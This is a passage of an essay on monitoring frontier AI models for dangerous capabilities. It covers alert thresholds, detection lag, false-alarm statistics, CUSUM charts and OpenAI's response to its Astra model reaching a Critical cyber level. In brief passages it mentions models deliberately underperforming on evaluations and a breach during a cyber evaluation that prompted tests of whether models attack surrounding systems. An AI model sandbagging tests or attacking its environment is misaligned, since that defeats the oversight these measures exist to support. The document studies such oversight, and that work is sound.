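After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. But if Google finds that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". Critics can fairly object that the threshold does not constrain Google if the company can raise it after every alert.

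There are good reasons to let developers raise an alert threshold after a model crosses it. Developers set thresholds before they know how well a test score tracks the danger. A model may pass a test of exploit writing and then fail at every later step of a realistic attack, which would show that the test was too easy. If the developer left the threshold unchanged, every later model would trip it, and the alert would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

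A developer can use the buffer formula to check whether a change to an alert threshold is justified or merely convenient. The formula calculates the alert threshold from the capability threshold, the pace of progress, the testing interval, the response time and the allowances, so a developer who wants to raise the alert should be able to say which of these has changed. In the worked example, a company whose 27-hour model has passed the 23-hour alert can move the alert to 41 hours if it starts testing every three months. If it moves the alert but keeps testing every six months, a model that scores just under 41 hours could have a true capability of 61 hours, given the allowance, and would reach about 194 hours by the next test. The company could then pass its 160-hour capability threshold before any alert fired.

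Google can raise an alert for this reason only if it first judges that the model is far from the critical level. That is a real condition, but Google makes the judgement itself. The GovAI reviewer complains that the framework is unclear about who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree, and that it mentions outside experts only "as needed".

METR's template would make it harder to change alert thresholds quietly. The developer publishes two sets of scores, one below which it is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability and another that it would expect from a model that has it. Anyone can then see the buffer between them and notice when it shrinks. The developer also records and publicly justifies every change. Before the developer scales up a leading model, an outside party has to approve its argument that the next round of training will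 not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. Google could list its alert thresholds and any changes to them in the reports it already publishes on individual models, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

A published alert threshold would not bind a company permanently, because a company can change any level of a voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself to them. An adjustable alert therefore does not seem to restrain a developer, but it can force an investigation at a useful time. The restraint has to come from the capability threshold and from whoever can enforce it. Google DeepMind's first framework linked the alert more closely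 to restraint. If a model reached the alert before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

### A model of what tests miss

The buffer formula treats measurement error as a single allowance. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out where such errors come from and how they delay a warning. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and imagine a test for every level. They assume a model always fails tests for levels it has not reached, so there are no false alarms. Tests for levels it has reached may miss the ability, and a function *r*(*y*), the test sensitivity, describes how reliably they detect it at level *y*. Evaluators report the highest level at which a test detected the ability.

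If the model's true level is *y<sub>t</sub>*, the chance that the reported level is no higher than *ŷ* is

$$F(\hat y) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

This is the chance that every test between *ŷ* and the true level missed. When the sensitivity has a constant value *k*, the chance of having noticed that a model crossed a threshold *y*\* is

$$1-e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$$

Just after the crossing, this chance is close to zero, because the model can pass hardly any of the tests above the line. The chance rises as the model improves and can pass more of them, so detection lags behind the crossing. The estimate is also biased downward, because a missed ability lowers it and nothing can push it above the true value. The average shortfall soon settles at about 1/*k*.

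In the simplest simulation, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and the model gains one point per time step. With a good set of tests, detection comes 0.5 steps late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it comes 1.5 steps late, and a little under 10% of the time the evaluators never notice the crossing. Setting sensitivity to 2 for the good tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones reproduces these figures.

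Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The good set now misses the crossing about 10% of the time, and the weaker one about 40%. The weaker set's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though its tests have got worse, because the average includes only the crossings it detected. An evaluator with a record of prompt alerts may therefore still miss many crossings. If the danger threshold lies in the poorly tested range, each set misses it more than 80% of the time.

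Evaluators who concentrate sensitive tests above level 6 will probably still notice the crossing, but about one step later than with even coverage, and they will see almost nothing of the model's approach to the threshold. Spending the whole budget on tests just above the current frontier also fails when progress is uncertain, because each underestimate leads evaluators to aim the next tests too low. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

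In another simulation, competition makes companies cut their spending on new tests as their models become more capable. The early tests work well and the bias shrinks for a while. Then the models outgrow the tests, and a large bias appears just past the danger threshold. The good record until then would have encouraged people to think they understood the danger.

These results can be used in the buffer formula by treating one point on the danger scale as one doubling of the time horizon. Good tests, with a sensitivity of 2, then underestimate a model by half a doubling on average, which requires an allowance of 1.4. Weak tests, with a sensitivity of 0.5, underestimate it by two doublings on average and require an allowance of 4. In the worked example, the alert would be set at 24 hours with good tests and at nine hours with weak ones.

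The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers do not expect all their assumptions to hold in practice. Real tests produce false positives, and dangers cannot all be measured on one scale. The researchers also looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that the tests' sensitivities would be hard to work out from them. The most optimistic assumption is probably that each test gives an independent chance of detection. If a poor prompt or a model's deliberate underperformance spoils one test, it is likely to spoil the others as well. If a shared fault like this affected 10% of assessments, the chance of a miss could not fall below 10%, however many tests the evaluators added.

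### Does progress come smoothly?

A buffer based on a doubling time also assumes that growth will continue at its recent pace, but the pace can change. On METR's original tasks, time horizons doubled steadily, about every seven months, from 2019 to 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's estimate of the doubling time in November 2026 was still 3.6 months.

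A developer who missed the change would have kept the alert at 48 hours. With the 1.5-fold allowance included, a model just below that level would cross the 160-hour line after about four months, two months before the next test.

Well-informed people were slow to see the acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reports that full-year forecasts for software engineering made on 14 January 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. It therefore seems unwise to base a buffer on the best guess of the doubling time. Assuming a shorter doubling time, say three months, would lower the alert threshold in the main example from 23 hours to about 17.

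Single models can also jump ahead of a trend. Lee reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time implies a factor of about 1.5. The error margins were so wide that the jump may not have been real. Even if it was, a buffer like the one in the example could absorb it, because that buffer allows for 3.2-fold growth between tests. Growth beyond that shortens the response time, and at 4.7-fold none is left. A jump of more than sevenfold would also use up the allowances and take a model from just below the alert to beyond the capability threshold in a single interval.

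One indicator can show a jump in capability where another does not. When METR published its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, one forecaster worried that the model had "broken" the time-horizon chart. Marcus replied that Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch AI's broader index. METR's chart, which is based on software tasks, is probably more relevant than Epoch's index to a threshold for cyber attacks or automated research. Naam examined OpenAI's records of its own research from June to October and found slower growth than in METR's trend or in forecasts based on it. A developer could use that slower rate to justify a smaller buffer, but only if it also defined the capability threshold in terms of real research work, because a buffer is meaningless if its threshold and growth rate come from different scales.

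Danger can rise abruptly even when ability improves steadily. Bova and colleagues warn that danger may follow an S-shaped curve, with little change for a long time and then a steep climb. For example, if an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that fails at each step 20% of the time completes the attack in 11% of attempts. Halving the failure rate to 10% raises completions to 35%, and halving it again to 5% raises them to 60%. An alert based on the success rate at each step would detect the model's progress much earlier than one based on completed attacks, which would have little to detect until late in this process.

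More frequent testing protects against gradual acceleration, but it protects less against jumps within one training run. If a single run can triple the time horizon, the buffer has to cover at least a tripling. With two months to respond and the same 1.5-fold allowance, the alert threshold would then have to stay at about 24 hours, even if the developer tested every finished model on the day it was ready. To raise the threshold safely, the developer would have to test versions saved partway through the run.

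## Choosing when an alert fires: false alarms, misses and delay

When a model's score is close to an alert threshold, a different set of questions, or a second run on the same ones, might put it on the other side. Someone therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before an alert fires. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but it also means missing some real changes and detecting others late.

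### How much of a score is luck

Evaluators can estimate the luck in a score by treating the test questions as a random sample from a very large pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For *n* questions with right or wrong answers and a score of *p*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

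$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, or 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 exploit tasks in the earlier example came from 50 programs with four flaws each, and that a model exploits either all the flaws in a program or none. The test would then amount to 50 questions, with a standard error of 7.1 points. In a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gave. A model's answers also vary by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that a model's scores on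 two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has raised a score from 50% to 55%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call the power of the test. It is looking only for a rise, so it uses a one-sided test. If each version gets its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is

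$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{6.19 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}240$$

Here δ is the change to be detected, 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. With 200 questions per version, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 5 points, and the new version must score at least 8.2 points higher to trigger the alert. The developer would detect a true rise of 5 points only 26% of the time.

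The developer can use far fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. Some questions are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Only the questions on which the versions differ show how performance has changed. If 12.5% of the questions go from wrong to right and 7.5% go from right to wrong, the score rises by 5 points and the developer needs about 490 questions instead of 1,240. If 7.5% go from wrong to right and 2.5% go from right to wrong, the score rises by the same amount, but about 240 questions are enough.

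Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also helps detect smaller differences. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that chance in the answers typically causes more error than the choice of questions, so averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. Miller advises against setting the sampling randomness to zero instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions, for example by turning a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right.

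Pairing helps show whether a model has changed, but not whether it is above or below a fixed threshold. A developer who wants to know whether a model can solve more than 55% of exploit tasks has no second version to compare it with, and must either use more tasks or accept more error.

### What a false alarm and a miss cost

How much tolerance is reasonable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* now be the probability that a model has crossed the line, given all the evidence. If the developer raises an alert, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − *p*) times *C<sub>false</sub>*, the cost of a needless response. If it does nothing, the expected cost of a miss is *p* times *C<sub>miss</sub>*. Raising the alert is cheaper when

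$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false}+C_{miss}}$$

If a false alarm costs $1 million in retesting and delay, and a miss costs $19 million, the developer should act whenever the probability of a real problem is above 5%. If a miss costs $99 million, the developer should act whenever that probability is above 1%.

The probability in this rule is the chance that a model has crossed the line given its test result, which is different from the test's false alarm rate. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has crossed the line at 10% before testing, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed, and the test would catch 80 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 that had not crossed. A flagged model therefore has a 64% chance of having crossed (80 out of 125), and a model that passes has a 2.3% chance. If the limit is 5%, the developer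 can rely on a pass. If the limit is 1%, the developer should raise the alert whatever the result, and would need a better test for the result to affect the decision.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the cost of a catastrophe or the probability before testing. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for false alarms while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. A company that counted only $1 million of a $99 million loss as its own would wait until the probability reached 50%. Writing down the assumed costs would at least let outsiders see whose losses they include.

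### "Cannot rule out" and "shown to have crossed"

Developers rarely publish how they weigh false alarms against misses. More often, they state a standard of proof, and its wording determines who has the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. For example, if a capability threshold is a true success rate of 75% and the test has 200 tasks, then at 95% confidence a score below about 70% rules out a crossing and a score above about 80% shows one. Scores in between are inconclusive. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, they all trigger a response unless the developer can prove that the model is below the threshold, whereas under a "shown to have crossed" standard, none of them does, and whoever wants to act has to prove that the model has crossed it.

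The two standards also give developers different incentives to test. On a test of only 20 tasks, solving at least 19 would show that a model had crossed the threshold, and solving 11 or fewer would rule that out. A developer bound by "shown to have crossed" could therefore avoid triggering the response by running a small test. One bound by "cannot rule out" gains from testing more thoroughly, since 800 tasks would narrow the range of inconclusive scores to between about 72% and 77%. This is a strong reason to prefer "cannot rule out" for severe dangers. But under that standard, every new model triggers the response if no test is good enough to rule the danger out.

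In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models against a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the line for biological and chemical risks, and said that stronger conclusions would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. OpenAI and other developers have added safeguards to new models because of similar uncertainty.

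The burden of proof also matters when a developer claims that an update changed nothing. Two versions that both score 50% on separate sets of 200 questions could still differ by about 8 points in either direction, at 90% confidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets equivalence bounds in advance, which define the largest difference that counts as no change. If the bound is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within 5 points of zero. The method also compares two samples from the same model, where any alarm must be false.

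### Forty indicators at once

A dashboard with many indicators multiplies the opportunities for error. If a developer tests 40 indicators every week at a 1% false alarm rate, and nothing ever changes, it should expect

$$40 \times 52 \times 0.01 \approx 21$$

false alarms a year. If the indicators are independent, about a third of all weeks will have at least one.

The figure also assumes that the standard errors are correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If they are half what they should be, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% has an actual rate of about 12%, and the dashboard produces about 250 false alarms a year.

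The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of indicators. Each of the 40 indicators then has an error rate of 0.025%, and the whole dashboard raises a false alarm about once every two years. The correction also lowers power. An indicator now has to move 3.5 standard errors to fire instead of 2.3, so the chance of catching a rise of three standard errors in a given week falls from 75% to 32%. Restoring the 75% chance would take nearly twice as many questions.

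The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, say to 10%, and requires less evidence for each alarm when many indicators move together, so it suits a broad update that shifts a dozen scores at once. When only one dangerous skill rises, however, it requires almost as much evidence as Bonferroni.

A developer can retest only the indicators that fire, using fresh questions. If the second test also has a 1% false alarm rate, confirmed false alarms fall from 21 a year to about one every five years, with 21 extra retests a year. A rise of three standard errors would trigger both tests 56% of the time, or more often if the retest uses more questions. Since a retest is usually a small burden compared with a wrong decision, retesting seems the best default. The developer could also divide the error rate unevenly, giving the indicators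 for exploit writing or virology a larger share than those for translation.

Merging indicators reduces the number of tests, but it can hide a change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even when an expensive AI judge checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it, even though the Bonferroni correction made each test stricter.

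### Testing the same indicator every week

Even with a single indicator, any test designed for one use will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if the developer repeats it indefinitely (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). With a 5% false alarm rate and independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Many teams watch a rolling average and rerun a standard 5% test whenever a new result arrives. Li found that this procedure raised false alarms in 75% of runs on data in which nothing changed. When the data did contain a change, 16 of the procedure's 60 detections came before it. A team using this method might think its monitor was very sensitive when it was mostly reacting to noise.

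### Adding up small deviations

Cumulative sum charts, or CUSUM, are built for repeated readings. The British statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It adds up small deviations that would each look like noise. To detect a rise, the monitor updates a running total after each reading:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

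Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is how far the reading is from its baseline, in standard errors. The reference value *k* is subtracted each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds *h*, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best *k* is half the shift one wants to detect, and 0.5 is a common default.

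Suppose a developer gives a deployed model 200 new exploit tasks every week. The baseline success rate is 40%, the standard error is 3.5 points, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4. An update in week 6 raises the model's true rate by 3.5 points.

| Week | Score | Distance from baseline (*z*) | Running total (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 37.0% | −0.86 | 0 |
| 3 | 44.0% | 1.14 | 0.64 |
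| 4 | 39.0% | −0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 40.5% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 6 | 45.5% | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 42.5% | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 44.5% | 1.29 | 2.07 |
| 9 | 46.5% | 1.86 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 0.57 | 3.50 |
| 11 | 45.5% | 1.57 | 4.57 |

The alarm sounds in week 11. A rule that tested each week separately at 1% would have fired only at a score above 48.2%, which the model never reached. The running total was last at zero in week 5, which suggests the change came in week 6, so an engineer would know which update to examine.

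The choice of *h* sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The usual measure is the average run length, which SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. Standard tables give these values for *k* = 0.5:

| *h* | Average readings to a false alarm | Average readings to detect a rise of one standard error | Of two standard errors |
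|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With weekly readings, a CUSUM threshold of *h* = 4 gives a false alarm about every six and a half years for one indicator, or about six a year for a dashboard with 40 indicators. Raising *h* to 5 reduces the dashboard's false alarms to about two a year but adds two weeks to the time needed to detect the smaller rise. A rule that used only the latest reading, with the same false alarm rate as *h* = 4, would take about 25 weeks to detect that rise. The single-reading rule is faster for a sudden jump of three standard errors, taking 1.7 readings compared with 2.2 for the CUSUM, so many monitors use both.

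These figures depend heavily on the baseline. If the true baseline in the example is 40.9% rather than 40%, the average time to a false alarm at *h* = 4 drops from 335 weeks to 77. Even with about 16 weeks of readings, the estimated baseline will be within 0.9 percentage points of the true one only about two times in three. The tables also assume independent readings, which is reasonable for fresh test questions but not for telemetry. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that each conversation depends on what came before.

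CUSUM also needs frequent readings. A developer that runs a full test of biological weapons capability every six months would wait four years for eight readings. CUSUM suits telemetry and cheap weekly tests of a deployed system. For rarer, more expensive evaluations, developers have to rely on large samples and a safety buffer.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however often someone checks and whenever they decide to stop. Such a test tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set to fire at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever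 firing falsely.

For a model that normally solves 40% of tasks, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 1.3 after each success and by 0.8 after each failure. The average factor is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the success rate rises to 50%, the wealth grows by about 2% per task and reaches $20 after roughly 150 tasks. The monitor may adjust the size of its bets as results come in, but it has to set each bet before the next result is available. With 40 indicators, a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold from $20 to $800.

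Li's proof of this guarantee requires only bounded scores and an accurate baseline, not a long trial period to calibrate the alarm. Tests with this guarantee usually take longer to detect a change. *What Changed?* (2026) reports no false alarms from such a test and a 20% longer delay. Farran's version took substantially longer than its competitors to detect changes that affected only part of the data.

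A long quiet period can also slow detection. In the example, the gambler typically has about six cents left after 100 ordinary tasks, and winning back the dollar takes nearly 150 tasks at the new success rate. Monitors can avoid this by restarting the bet regularly. The guarantee also covers only the time up to an alarm, after which the monitor starts again with a new baseline. To limit false alarms over many restarts, the developer has to divide its error rate among the periods, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on.

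For a routine dashboard, a CUSUM with a known rate of false alarms is probably good enough. An anytime-valid test is worth the delay when an alarm triggers an expensive response, or when a regulator has to trust a result from a company that could check its data as often as it liked.

Neither method can correct a faulty AI judge. If the judge starts marking answers more strictly, every score falls. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have graded and has the judge regrade them regularly. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect those answers, so if their grades change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the monitor identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs.

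### Watch, warning and critical

Xie lists several possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. They differ greatly in cost, so it makes little sense to demand the same evidence for all of them. The cost rule gives a natural set of levels. Suppose that failing to act on a real crossing costs 100 units:

| Level | Response | Cost if needless | Act when the probability exceeds |
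|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Retest within a week | 1 | 1% |
| Warning | Add safeguards and restrict access | 10 | 9% |
| Critical | Suspend the deployment | 100 | 50% |

A separate level is justified only if it leads to a different response. If "watch" and "warning" both result in an email to the same team, the developer should merge them. The losses here are invented, and for a possible catastrophe all three probabilities would be much lower. If a miss caused a loss of 10,000 units, suspension would be justified at a probability of 1%.

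Shanghai AI Lab's framework sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment in the yellow zone, and for suspending development, deployment or both in the red zone. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed the yellow line as an early warning below the red one, with basic testing for models below the yellow line and stricter assurance for those above it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework calls for more protection and oversight when a model approaches the yellow line, even if it has not crossed it.

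In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found no model in the red zone for any risk, and none in the yellow zone for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming, and most models were in it for persuasion. The framework is useful in that it sets a different response for each zone, but a zone that contains most models no longer helps anyone decide which to examine first. Concordia AI, which developed the framework with the laboratory, may face the same problem with its own risk monitor. In August 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

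### Flickering alerts

An alert can switch on and off repeatedly when a model is close to the threshold. If the threshold and the model's true success rate are both exactly 55% and the developer tests the model weekly, each reading is about equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. The alert's status will change about 26 times a year even though the model stays the same.

To keep an alert from repeatedly switching on and off, engineers use hysteresis: the alert switches on at one level and off at a lower one. A thermostat does the same to stop a boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds. If the alert comes on above 55% and clears only below 48%, which is two standard errors lower on a 200-task test, its status changes about twice a year. However, the alert will stay on longer after a real improvement. If the true rate falls to 50%, the alert takes three or four weeks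 to clear on average.

Automatic clearing works well for alerts on a service's error rate but less well for alerts on a dangerous ability. A model that wrote working exploits last month can almost certainly still write them with the same weights and tools, so a lower score probably reflects chance, a stricter filter or deliberate underperformance. A developer should clear a critical alert only after someone has explained why the score fell.

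### Alert fatigue and recalibration

Frequent false alarms wear down the people who have to respond. If a monitor raises 21 false alarms a year and one real one, an analyst who takes each seriously will be wrong 21 times out of 22, so dismissing alarms soon becomes a sensible habit. If the team ends up investigating only half of its alarms, it has an even chance of ignoring the real one. A less sensitive monitor can therefore catch more real problems if people still investigate its alarms.

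Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and record how many occur. Organisations should also set a target for the average time to detection and decide in advance what happens if they exceed it, such as an external audit. Under their guidelines, monitoring software can reduce the load by ranking alerts, merging duplicates and sending each alert to the right team, but it must not hide alerts in high-severity categories or new kinds of anomaly. Any rule that suppresses alerts must be open to audit.

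A team can easily count false alarms but may never learn which changes its alerts missed. It can estimate how often this happens by introducing known changes, for example by secretly substituting a stronger model for a week and checking whether an alert fires.

Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recalibrating thresholds and baselines regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in use. New tests also require recalibration. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added 17 complex scenarios to the test of autonomous cyber attacks when they updated Shanghai AI Lab's assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The success rate that marked the yellow line on the old tasks would not indicate the same level of capability on the new ones.

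But recalibration can hide a slow change. Suppose a model's success rate on exploits rises by two points a month through small updates, and the developer resets the baseline every month. Each reading is expected to be at most about two points above the current baseline, so the CUSUM will probably not raise an alert, even though the rate rises by 24 points in a year. Logging each recalibration, as Sidhu and colleagues advise, helps an auditor reconstruct what happened. To catch the rise as it happens, the developer should also compare every reading with a baseline that it never resets.

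## What follows an alert: decisions, deadlines and legal duties

An alert reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of dangerous crossings, the developer acts on half of its alerts, and the safeguards it then adds prevent 80% of the harm. The share of harm prevented is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 36\%$$

A monitor that detects 99% of crossings would raise this to about 40%. Acting on 90% of the alerts from the original monitor would raise it to 65%. Outsiders can rarely estimate how often a company acts, because companies don't publish most of their alerts and responses. The fullest public record is about Astra, the OpenAI model that triggered the company's highest cybersecurity level in August 2026.

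### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

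The company described wider measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant part of the work with Astra were still on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared the threshold met. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large training run had restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying customers. The standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI limited those abilities to a group of testers, with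 wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI's standard of proof was "cannot rule out", so the Astra-specific controls began on 7 August. If OpenAI had waited until it was convinced that the model had crossed the line, the controls would have begun 25 days later, two days before release.

Even so, the warning came late. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, and it had published no alert level between High and Critical. Its response therefore began when Astra might already have crossed the Critical threshold, and the company had to stop work while it built the controls. An alert some months earlier, with the kind of safety buffer described above, might have avoided much of the interruption.

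Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for release. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. These figures cover only the model's own resistance. Classifiers outside the model, account checks and a team on call add further protection, and OpenAI judged under its own framework that together they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

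### What the alert caused, and what the Hugging Face breach caused

The Hugging Face breach involved a different OpenAI model and happened during a cyber evaluation shortly before the Astra finding. Both events led to new controls within a few weeks, so not all of those controls can be credited to the capability threshold.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach |
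| Stronger isolation of training and test environments | Hugging Face breach, then made stricter for Astra |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Threshold alert |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, as well as training and tests | Threshold alert |
| Encryption and tighter access for saved versions of Astra | Threshold alert |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Both, in unclear proportions |
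| Tests of whether a model attacks the systems around its assigned task | Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in different ways. On 18 August it cited both events and rapid progress in its internal research. On 1 September it said it had paused after the breach to harden its training infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development for safety reasons.

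The breach alone would probably have led to some pause, because it had exposed weaknesses that affected every powerful model in training. The threshold's clearest effects are narrower and include the extra controls on Astra, the delay to parts of its development and the restrictions on its release. Because these affected a valuable product, they are stronger evidence for capability thresholds than any written policy. But we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have accepted the same delay without a recent breach.

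### Had Astra really reached the Critical level?

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, puts Astra's score on the second test at 39.0%. The new flaws may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the second score also has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

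During the same test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These verified successes are stronger evidence of capability than the percentages.

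From what OpenAI has published, they still don't obviously amount to "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A sceptic could reasonably have placed Astra just below the threshold on the first route, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

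Better public evidence for the second route came on 1 December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Its designers had deliberately left no way in. The network had separate sections for the office, administrators and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. A model had to recover the stored password code of the research section's administrator account, and was given only that objective.

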